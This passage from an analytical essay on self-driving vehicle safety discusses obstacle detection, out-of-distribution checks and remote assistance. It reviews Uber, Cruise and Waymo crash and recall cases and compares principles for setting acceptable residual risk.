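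A developer could find out which case fits its own roads by counting the types that appear only once in its log. After 10 million miles in the first case, the fleet has met nearly every type several times, and on average fewer than one of the 1,000 types has appeared exactly once. In the second case, about 9,050 of the 9,516 types seen so far have appeared exactly once. These logs are easy to tell apart, but deciding what counts as a type is difficult, as it is with the Good-Turing estimate.

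The number of hazard types depends on the vehicle as well as the road, so a developer can reduce it through design. If a vehicle must recognize an object to avoid it, then a mattress, a paddling pool and a roll of carpet are three hazards, each needing its own fix, but they are a single hazard for a vehicle that stops for anything solid. The developer of such a vehicle can argue that it treats anything solid in its path as an obstacle, becomes more cautious when its confidence is low, and stops safely or asks a person for help when it cannot continue.

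### Stopping for anything solid

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a vehicle can avoid collisions without classifying anything. The vehicle has to reach its destination while staying out of the space that obstacles occupy, and it does not need to know which obstacle fills which part of that space. It needs the distance to the nearest edge, within a known error, and a line on the road that it must not cross. Underestimating the distance makes the ride less comfortable, but overestimating it can cause a crash. Classification is still useful for predicting movement and planning a smooth trip.

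Their detector uses no neural network. It separates lidar points on the flat road from everything else by geometry, which lets engineers work out its limits on paper. They guarantee detection of an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*

where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Take *a* = 0.003 and *b* = 5 centimeters for illustration. An object 90 meters away must then be at least 32 centimeters high. For a mattress 20 centimeters thick, the guarantee begins at 50 meters. With the braking figures used for the running example, a vehicle can stop within 50 meters from about 78 km/h, so the guarantee supports that speed and not 108 km/h.

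To support this claim, a safety case must derive the limit, show through tests that it holds for slopes, wet asphalt and dark foam, and provide data on the heights of objects found on the road. The obvious failure case is an object below the limit. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, note that methods for removing the ground from lidar data are often sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. The claim also doesn't cover hazards that are not solid obstacles, such as a flooded road, or that depend on meaning, such as the worker's stop sign.

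*Perception Simplex* (2022) adds a detector of this kind to ordinary driving software as a safety layer. If the software misses an obstacle and a collision threatens, the safety layer takes control and abandons the trip. Koopman had proposed the same division for control and planning in 2018, with a "doer" that drives and a simple "checker" that is responsible for safety, but his slide on validating machine-learned perception contained only question marks.

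Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, acknowledge that the earlier design can only stop fully and can be overcautious even when the driving software has made no mistake. In their version, the safety layer first sends the driving software the constraint its plan violates and requests another plan. The new plan might be a lane change instead of an emergency stop. If that plan also fails the check, the safety layer takes over.

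They prove that the action finally chosen always satisfies the safety constraints, assuming that the check never approves an unsafe action, the vehicle starts in a state from which a safe action is always available, and the safety layer operates within its stated limits. The thin mattress at 108 km/h breaks the third assumption if the detector has the illustrative limits above. The proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to that collision.

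### SMIRK and the check for unfamiliar inputs

The second claim, that low confidence leads to caution, requires a way to measure confidence. A classifier's score is a poor guide because networks are often very confident when they should not be. Many developers therefore add an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates how far an input differs from the training data. Abrecht and colleagues mention this kind of monitoring as one way to reduce the risk from unseen objects. The safety case must show how often the detector catches objects that were not used to build or tune it, how often it raises false alarms, and that the vehicle's response to an alarm reduces risk.

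*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a machine-learned component with such a check. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and its code, data and safety argument are public. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

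SMIRK brakes only if an object passes a series of checks. When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learned to do this on the training images, so a large reconstruction error suggests something unfamiliar. A few rules then reject physically implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian.

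An unfamiliar object therefore cancels the braking. The team chose this because the car has a human driver. In its hazard analysis, missing a pedestrian was very severe, but the driver could usually still brake. Unnecessary braking could also be fatal, and the driver had almost no chance to counteract it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, gives the same reason and names rear-end collisions as the danger.

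Engineers who had not built the network tested it on about 209,000 simulated images of pedestrians and objects that it had not seen in training. The pedestrians were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, and the objects were cubes and pyramids.

| Result | Limit set by the team | Network alone | Network with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
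| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Missed images of the woman, all distances | None | 74 | 87 |
| Missed images of the construction worker, all distances | None | 54 | 2,600 |

The check let SMIRK meet all its requirements, including one on false detections that it would otherwise have failed, but the system then missed about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Nearly all of the additional misses involved the construction worker, evidently because he differed too much from the training figures, who were two men and a woman in casual or office clothes. The case resembles Koopman and Widen's example of the worker in yellow, except that the network did recognize the person and the safety check rejected the detection.

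The complete system did better in simulated drives. It braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23 of them. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 meters ahead. The system never braked for a basic shape in the 13 scenarios that contained one.

Those shapes are weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar objects on a real road. The simulated world contained five, and the team had to include one, the cylinder, in the training images before the network could tell shapes from people. The autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off below 10 meters. SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so misjudging a real person in one frame can cancel the braking. The team states these limits and forbids use in a real car. The safety case shows that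 a small, fully specified system can meet its stated requirements, but not that the check would work on objects outside the simulator's catalog.

By design, SMIRK would not brake for the mattress. Either the first network detects no pedestrian, or it misclassifies the mattress as one and the check cancels the braking. The driver and other systems must handle such objects. A driverless vehicle would instead have to slow down when the check flags something unfamiliar, so each false alarm would cause needless braking.

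### How often the checks miss real objects

Nekrasov and colleagues built a better test by recording lidar and camera data of real objects that the usual training sets do not contain, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. They placed most of the objects on quiet roads themselves and found a few on public roads. They were motivated by road safety, citing AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and about 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014. The methods they adapted from camera research did poorly, and the networks tended to label the strange objects as something familiar with high confidence.

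Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) greatly improved results on this test in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They show an ordinary network labeling an armchair on the road as "road", like the mattress in the running example. To train a better detector, they took patches of road in existing lidar scans, raised some of the points in a smooth random pattern and marked the bumps as anomalies. They also corrected the scores because a few classes, such as road and buildings, supply most of the points.

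The raised patches are a clever choice because they don't depend on a list of objects, and a low, smooth bump is also a fair imitation of a mattress. Camera researchers often rely on a list of objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for instance, trains its detector on street scenes with objects pasted in from a collection of everyday photographs.

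On the hidden test recordings, average precision for single lidar points, which rewards finding anomalous points without flagging ordinary ones, rose from about 5 to 61 percent. The new method found only 26 percent of whole objects, the same share as an older method, but with fewer false alarms. Its scores imply about three false objects for every two real ones, compared with roughly 90 for each real one with the older method.

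Some of the missing 74 percent may be objects that were detected with inaccurate outlines. This kind of scoring normally counts an object as found only if the flagged points match its outline well, and Li and colleagues report trouble with exact boundaries. A vehicle could still brake for an armchair whose outline it detected inaccurately. But the test is also too easy in one way, because it leaves out objects beyond 50 meters and those with very few lidar points. At 108 km/h, the vehicle has to detect the mattress at 90 meters.

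These results also bear on the objection that a detector of unfamiliar objects has unknowns of its own. Developers train it and set its threshold using examples, and the next object may resemble none of them. If the vehicle meets one solid object per 100,000 kilometers, as assumed earlier, it can be allowed to fail in at most one encounter in 1,000. A detector that finds one object in four, or even nine in ten, cannot meet that limit alone. It can help if it finds objects that the geometric detector misses, but both may use the same lidar, and a mattress that returns few points is hard for either to detect.

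### Asking a person for help

A vehicle that detects that it can't interpret its surroundings can stop and contact a remote assistant, who sees its sensor data and either advises it or decides for it. Koopman argues that robotaxi companies have already conceded his point by relying on these assistants. He considers the arrangement sensible and unavoidable for now except under very restricted conditions. It is safe only if four conditions hold.

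The vehicle must detect when it needs human help. Koopman calls this far from solved, because machine-learned systems tend to be overconfident about cases they were not trained on. If a mattress is in the lane but the vehicle's object list shows the lane as empty, the vehicle has no basis for requesting help. The third claim therefore fails if either of the first two does.

The assistant also has to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened before the call. If the vehicle has driven over something and stopped, a live forward view won't show whether the object is still underneath.

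Third, the assistant needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. Understanding a scene can take tens of seconds, and a vehicle at 108 km/h covers 900 meters in 30 seconds, so an assistant can't help it avoid a mattress 100 meters ahead. The vehicle has to stop or steer around the object by itself. The assistant can then help it leave, though company policy may forbid moving the vehicle remotely.

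Assistants make mistakes that the vehicle cannot correct. If an assistant wrongly identifies whether a traffic light is red, the vehicle has no better source to check the answer against. Koopman wants assistants to be trained, qualified and monitored to keep such errors rare.

The evidence for these conditions would include the share of confusing situations in which vehicles actually called, how long assistants took to respond, and how often they were wrong. Averages can hide a shortage of assistants. Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles calls once every five hours and each call takes two minutes. On average, about seven assistants are busy at once, so a staff of 20 seems more than enough. But if a power cut puts out the traffic lights and 300 vehicles call at once, the last one waits almost half an hour, possibly in the middle of a junction. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, and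 for hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet experienced.

A stationary vehicle is fairly safe at the roadside, but in the middle lane of a motorway it is an obstacle to traffic behind it. The developer therefore needs separate evidence on stopping that shows how often the vehicle will stop in such places and how often others will hit it.

### The price of caution

Critics can therefore say that the approach replaces one hazard with another, needless braking. A vehicle that scans the road ten times a second at 108 km/h makes about 33 million scans in 100,000 kilometers. If one scan in a million causes needless hard braking, the vehicle brakes needlessly about 33 times over that distance, in which it meets one solid object. If one in 1,000 of these events ends in a rear-end collision, there are about 33 such collisions per 100 million kilometers, while the example's limit for all collisions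 is one.

Requiring an alarm to persist for several scans removes much of the random noise, but at that speed the vehicle travels 15 meters during half a second of confirmation. The requirement also doesn't filter out a real cardboard box, which triggers the detector in every scan. The vehicle then has to stop for harmless objects or go back to using the filters that removed the mattress.

Following drivers can respond more easily to gentler braking, but it requires an earlier warning. To slow from 108 to 78 km/h at 2 m/s², starting half a second after the alarm, and still have 50 meters left in which to stop, the vehicle must raise the alarm about 170 meters from the mattress. For emergency braking, 90 meters is enough. Gentle braking is better suited to lasting conditions, such as glare or heavy spray, in which the vehicle can slow down before any particular object appears.

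Olson would rather make vehicles better at reasoning. He told Tech Brew that a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons can handle situations she has never seen because she can think them through. A vehicle with that ability might work out that a gray slab behind a furniture van is probably a mattress, and that a box tumbling in the wind is probably empty. This would address the needless braking that a purely geometric detector cannot avoid. But the safety argument would then depend on recognition again, and the developer would need evidence that the vehicle reasons correctly about objects missing from its tests.

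## What crashes and recalls show about learning from the field

Public records of crashes and recalls involving robotaxis and test vehicles can help determine whether the hazards these vehicles met in service were foreseeable, and whether a fix for one hazard also works for similar ones. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the reports that companies file when they recall vehicles. Companies usually own the driverless cars they recall, so they send the cars new software or restrict where they drive, and rarely need a workshop.

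### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB on when the system detected her, and *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, describes what happened next.

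| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Her label changes several times, and each change resets the tracking |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the vehicle's lane; the system treats her as stationary and plans to swerve around her |
| 1.2 | The system now has her as a bicycle moving into its path and drops the plan; the speed is 40 mph |
| 0.2 | The system alerts the safety driver to a gradual slowdown |

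Smart Cities Dive lists "pedestrian" among the changing labels, but the NTSB found that the system never correctly classified her as one.

At 40 mph, with the braking figures from the mattress example, a vehicle needs about 36 meters to stop, a distance it covers in two seconds at that speed. The system therefore detected Herzberg more than three seconds before it had to brake. It wasted that time because a tracker estimates where an object is going from its earlier positions, and Uber's software discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved almost 6 meters between the first detection and the plan to swerve, but the software still treated her as stationary.

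The unstable label is a performance insufficiency. The specification also had a gap, since Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber had not programmed the system to react to jaywalkers. This triggering condition was foreseeable because people cross roads away from crosswalks every day.

The crash is good evidence for designs that avoid any solid object, however the system labels it. It also shows that such a safeguard can end up disabled. Uber's developers had switched off the system's emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically, which left the safety driver as the last protection. She was watching a video, and less than five months earlier Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019).

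Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have been early enough to avoid it. But the developers had studied this crash in detail before Uber made the claim, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different pedestrian who is hard to classify.

### People who disappear from the data

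In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. As Koopman and Widen recount, the robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath.

The company tried to portray the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. Whether it was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Probably nobody had written a test in which a second car throws a person under the vehicle. But any developer can foresee that a vehicle will someday hit a person, who may then be lying where no sensor has a clear view. Koopman and Widen object to the vehicle moving at all before it had established where the pedestrian was. A rule against doing so would have covered every way a pedestrian could end up out of view, including this unusual one.

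In another crash, a robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its sensors had detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the rear. Adding more buses to the training data might not have helped, because the system had already detected the rear half and a later step discarded that detection.

A recall in November 2026 involved a similar case. A vehicle from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

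The Uber, Cruise and Waymo systems differed, as did the immediate causes, but each vehicle had information about a person and then lost it or stopped acting on it. A narrow lesson from the Tempe findings is to keep an object's history when its label changes. The broader lesson, to keep accounting for a person after perception loses track of her, would have been useful in all three cases.

### Recognized hazards, wrong responses

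Waymo's 2026 recall over flooded roads involved a poor response to a hazard, not a failure to recognise it. On 20 April, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the vehicle detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Slowing down was not enough, because the car needed to stop.

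The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo narrowed the vehicles' ODD the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from high-speed roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. Narrowing the ODD works for floods because forecasts and maps show roughly where they will occur.

An earlier recall involved objects more like the mattress. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The vehicles may have missed some of these barriers, since a chain across a driveway is thin and returns few lidar points, or they may have detected the barriers but misjudged them. NHTSA's description of the defect fits both explanations. Waymo had updated the software on every vehicle by 26 December 2024, more than four months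 before it filed the recall. None of the five later Waymo recalls discussed here involves a chain or a gate, which is mild evidence that the update worked.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. From September 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Government Technology quotes a complaint about one vehicle that did so while a student was still in the road.

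Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software had long contained features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted the behavior of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the path. The features had not caused this before the update.

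In ISO 21448's terms, a school bus is a known condition, and the insufficiency was in which of two rules took priority. The update seems to have moved a scenario the vehicles had handled into the hazardous area, where it was unknown until Waymo noticed it. Field monitoring picked up the first known event quite early, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November, eight weeks after that event, every affected vehicle had software that put waiting for the bus first. The vehicles received 12 citations in the meantime but hit nobody.

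Vehicles continued to pass school buses after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one such incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo vehicle was the first to stop, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

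This looks like the same failure but has a different cause. In the autumn, the software was already waiting for a bus when it drove on. In January, the system could not identify what it had detected with confidence and requested help from a person, as designers of cautious vehicles recommend, but the person gave the wrong answer. The November update could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this, because a fix removes one path to a hazardous behavior and there may be several.

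NHTSA is now investigating whether the update was adequate. In November 2026 it opened a query into 2,895 vehicles and stated that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). But the period after the update was also much longer. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the start of November 2026, about nine school weeks passed between the faulty release's wide deployment and the completed update, and perhaps 36 passed afterward. Over those periods, two thirds of the incidents would have come after the update even if it had halved the weekly rate. Outsiders can't calculate the actual rate because NHTSA withheld the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

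*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, a period that includes the summer holidays.

Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article as an example of failed retraining. A school district had tried to help Waymo train its vehicles to stop for buses. His definition of an edge case attributes any mistake not caused by broken equipment to too little training on the situation. That fits poorly with Waymo's explanation of the autumn incidents, which was that the cars had stopped or slowed for the buses, but a conflict between two parts of the software then made them continue. Tech Brew doesn't count school buses as edge cases, because they are relatively common.

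### Closed freeway lanes

The clearest evidence on whether fixes carry over comes from road construction. Koopman and Widen described robotaxis entering closed roads in 2024, including one that got stuck in wet concrete. Waymo's incidents on freeways began to accumulate two years later. The entries up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn counts come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

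| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six vehicles in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles near San Francisco drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software; freeway trips resume on 25 June |
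| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |

In April, the vehicles failed to recognize the signs. In May, according to Waymo, they either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding some other freeway hazard. Better recognition alone would not stop a vehicle that detects a construction zone but enters it to avoid another hazard. The June software therefore improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made vehicles slow down when they detected that they might be in one. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

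California's Department of Motor Vehicles decided this was not enough. On 5 November, three Waymos had entered a closed construction area on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. From 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It said the incursions had continued despite corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

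Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, its only remedy was to keep them off freeways. Waymo attributes the entries to "unusual circumstances" and has not published a detailed cause. Either the circumstances were the same as in spring and the June fix did not work, or they were new and the fix worked for the cases Waymo had studied but not for similar ones. Both possibilities count against trying to reach acceptable risk one repair at a time.

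The fix may have helped, but nobody outside Waymo can compare the incident rates before and after June, because the company has not published how many closed lanes its vehicles passed correctly. The 13 incidents recorded in April and May happened on only three dates, presumably because a gap in a row of cones can mislead every car that comes along. Treating them as independent events would greatly overestimate how much can be learned from them.

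The autumn events caused no reported collisions or injuries, but the state and the company still acted on them, as supporters of field monitoring recommend for harmless surprises. Restricting operation took days, while the repair took weeks and then proved insufficient.

### Unknown, or known and unaddressed

The public accounts rarely reveal what the developers had written in their specifications, so ISO's terms can only be applied to these cases approximately.

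| Case | Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | Unknown beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk | Unstable label; no provision for jaywalkers | No |
| Cruise, 2023 | Injured person under the vehicle | Lost track of her; moved without locating her | The exact sequence, perhaps |
| Waymo, chains and gates | Thin or gate-like barrier | Missed or misjudged the barrier | No |
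| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Stopped bus that the car seems to be blocking | Wrong priority after recognizing the bus | The effect of the update |
| Waymo, school bus, January 2026 | Bus whose signals the system was unsure of | Uncertain recognition, then a wrong human answer | No |
| Waymo, flooded road | Deep water on a faster road | Slowed instead of stopping | No |
| Waymo, closed lanes, spring 2026 | Ramp closure signs; cones with gaps | Missed the closure or gave it too little weight | No |
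| Waymo, police officer | Officer briefly hidden from view | Inadequate response to the officer's directions | The combination, perhaps |

None of the cases involves an object as strange as a paddling pool rolling down the motorway. A competent analyst could have listed every item in the second column before release, at least in general terms, which supports the view that analysis can find most triggering conditions. Analysts would have struggled, however, to predict how a particular version of the software would respond, for example that a better prediction method would make cars drive past school buses.

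Most of the failures also happened after detection. Uber's system had more than five seconds of data on Herzberg, and Waymo's system detected the flood. A team that counted only the objects its perception system missed would have overlooked much of what went wrong.

### Which hazards become public

These cases are a poor sample of all hazards because somebody had to notice each one. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report about a single incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms, but no comparable system records cars that narrowly miss a mattress in the road.

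Hazards that recur are also more likely to lead to recalls. Koopman and Widen say that NHTSA generally treats something as a safety defect when it can link a specific behavior to a pattern of losses. They cite an investigation and recall of a driver-assistance system involving at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, 15 injuries and a death. If a thousand different objects each caused one incident, NHTSA might have no pattern to investigate. The lack of strange objects in the recall record is therefore only weak evidence against a heavy tail.

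Companies know of many more events than they publish. The car that slowed for the bus on 22 September 2025 received no citation, and the public learned of it only because Waymo later had to provide a chronology for a recall. Waymo's internal records would show whether most surprises involve ordinary objects or unusual ones. Some public cases also remain unexplained. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

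### Crash rates for the whole fleet

A list of failures can make a safe fleet look dangerous, especially a growing one. The number of vehicles in Waymo's recalls rose from 1,212 to 4,488 between the chains-and-gates filing and November 2026, so one would expect more incidents even if each car had become safer. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives earlier company figures of 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 91 percent fewer with serious injuries.

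These differences are large, and the recalls don't disprove them. But Waymo made the comparisons itself, and Koopman and Widen warn that a fair human baseline is hard to establish. Human drivers cover more kinds of road and weather than a robotaxi does, and the result depends on how analysts correct for that. Waymo expanded onto freeways only in 2025, so its record probably comes mostly from slower streets.

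There is less data on deaths. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to Government Technology. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles used in the earlier statistical example, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of covering that distance without a death.

A crash rate also leaves out hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. The autumn freeway incidents did not add to Waymo's collision count, and neither would most undetected mattresses. At an assumed rate of one mattress per 10 million kilometers, a fleet would meet about 16 in 100 million miles. If 4 percent of these encounters cause harm, as in the earlier example, a fleet that detected none of the mattresses would average fewer than one harmful collision over that distance. Its overall crash rate would be almost the same as that of a fleet that stopped for every mattress.

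## Who decides that residual risk is acceptable, and by what measure

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 both let the developer choose the limit on acceptable residual risk, and regulators have so far mostly done the same. The choice matters because a robotaxi fleet could hit every mattress in its path and still crash less often than human drivers. Its developer could call the fleet acceptably safe under a limit on the overall crash rate, but probably not under a separate limit on crashes with debris.

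### Four principles for setting a limit

Betschinske and colleagues list four principles that ISO 21448 names for justifying an acceptance criterion, and the data that developers need for each.

| Principle | The risk is acceptable if | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Reducing it further is not practicable | Studies of whether further measures are feasible |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | It adds very little to the lowest death rate of any age group | Statistics from the market where the vehicle will drive |
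| Positive risk balance | The system prevents more harm than it causes | An analysis of how much harm the system prevents |
| At least as good as existing systems | It is no greater overall than that of a comparable system | Accident statistics, or the criteria that established systems meet |

Under the first principle, a developer keeps making improvements until the next one would cost far more than the harm it prevents, with no fixed number for acceptable risk. If a second lidar would halve the collisions with debris at a modest price, the developer has to fit it, however safe the vehicle already is. The fourth principle comes from the French phrase *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), so a new system may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in others.

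Developers may use other principles, and they must also take account of relevant laws. Betschinske and colleagues know of only one other principle, "effectively no fleet incidents". It aims for no incidents in the developer's own fleet, so the permitted incident rate falls as the fleet grows.

### Two limits for the mattress

A developer can apply a positive risk balance to the mattress by starting from how often human drivers crash because of debris. Annex C of ISO 21448 uses the same method for false braking. It combines a high estimate of the distance driven with a low estimate of the number of crashes, so that any error makes the limit stricter.

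Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the American road death rate at one per 74 million miles. With about 40,000 road deaths a year, this implies roughly 3 trillion miles, or 4.8 trillion kilometers, of driving. The AAA Foundation's figures for debris were about 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year. Human drivers therefore have about one debris crash per 96 million kilometers and one debris death per 38 billion kilometers. The crash rate happens to be close to the limit of one collision per 100 million kilometers in the earlier examples.

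Minimum endogenous mortality bases the risk limit on the death rate from all causes. Suppose, for illustration, that the age group with the lowest death rate loses 20 people in 100,000 each year, and that a new technology may add a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people. If each person rides 15,000 kilometers a year alone in an automated vehicle, the limit is one death per 1.5 billion kilometers. This is about 13 times stricter than the American average for human drivers, but it covers all the vehicle's hazards, so the developer must decide how much of that limit to allocate to debris.

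Debris causes about 0.3 percent of American road deaths, so that is one possible share. A developer who expects automated vehicles to have more trouble with strange objects than people do might set aside 10 percent. The last column assumes that one debris collision in 400 is fatal, as in the American figures.

| Principle and share for debris | Kilometers per debris death | Kilometers per debris collision |
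|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance, measured on debris alone | 38 billion | 96 million |
| Minimum endogenous mortality, 0.3% for debris | 480 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Minimum endogenous mortality, 10% for debris | 15 billion | 38 million |

The second principle is more than 12 times as strict as the first when the smaller share is used, but more lenient when the larger share is used. The strictest limit in the table is 32 times as strict as the loosest, and both follow from the same principle.

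The positive risk balance also depends on which human drivers the developer chooses for comparison. Koopman and Widen give a British rate of one death per 192 million miles, so matching British drivers is about 2.6 times as demanding as matching American ones. In Pennsylvania, the death rate on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A developer whose vehicles use only motorways could set itself an easier target by comparing them with drivers on all roads.

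### Adding up the hazards

A vehicle can meet a strict limit for each hazard and still be dangerous. In the model that Betschinske and colleagues derive from ISO 21448, developers set an acceptance criterion for one hazardous behavior, then repeat the procedure for the next. If a vehicle has 20 hazardous behaviors and each causes harm once per 100 million kilometers, the vehicle causes harm once per 5 million kilometers. Similarly, Koopman and Widen write that under ISO 26262, the car industry tends to reduce the risk of each hazard separately and to consider the system safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk.

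UL 4600 defines "acceptable" as "sufficient to achieve the overall item risk as determined in the safety case", where the item is the vehicle with its supporting systems. The limit for debris therefore has to fit within the developer's total for the whole item. But UL 4600 only strongly recommends summing the risks, and a developer who proposes a high total can meet the definition even if the summed risks are high.

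*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) quotes another prompt on risk assessment, which calls for "both probability and confidence for entire causal chain". For the mattress, the chain runs from the failed strap on the van to the injury in the next lane. A developer may have good statistics on lost cargo and on injuries but can only guess how often perception misses gray foam, and the confidence figure should reflect this.

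Salem and colleagues, who include engineers from the suppliers Bosch and ZF, explain why car companies have little practice in setting such totals. With driver assistance, the driver could overrule the system, so the driver's ability served as the measure of acceptable risk. Nothing equivalent exists at Level 3 and above. Salem and colleagues leave the limit out of their framework because they think society has to negotiate it.

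### The share left for unknown hazards

ISO 21448 requires the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios to meet the acceptance criteria too, and a total risk estimate under UL 4600 would be incomplete without it. Neither standard specifies what share of the total risk may come from unknown scenarios.

Suppose two developers both accept one harmful collision per 100 million kilometers. The first attributes 0.9 of a collision to known hazards and 0.1 to unknown ones. The second attributes 0.5 to each. Both report a total of 1.0, so an assessor who sees only the total cannot tell the two cases apart. But the second relies much more on its estimate for unknown hazards, which is harder to support. If both have underestimated the unknown part by a factor of five, the first vehicle's true total is 1.4 and the second's is 3.0.

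A smaller share is harder to demonstrate, so it is not automatically better. By the formula in Annex C, 95 percent confidence in the first developer's 0.1 would take 3 billion kilometers without an event from an unknown hazard, compared with 600 million for the second developer's 0.5. Few developers could drive either distance. Subtracting the measured risk of known hazards from the limit would not give a valid estimate for the unknown ones, because the total would then always equal the limit, however the vehicle handled unknown hazards.

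### Whether fewer deaths overall should decide

Many companies would skip this accounting and compare total risk with that of human driving. The idea of a positive risk balance became prominent in 2017, when a German government ethics commission made it a condition for licensing automated vehicles. German carmakers widely adopted it, and a white paper on BMW Group's press site sets out methods for demonstrating it.

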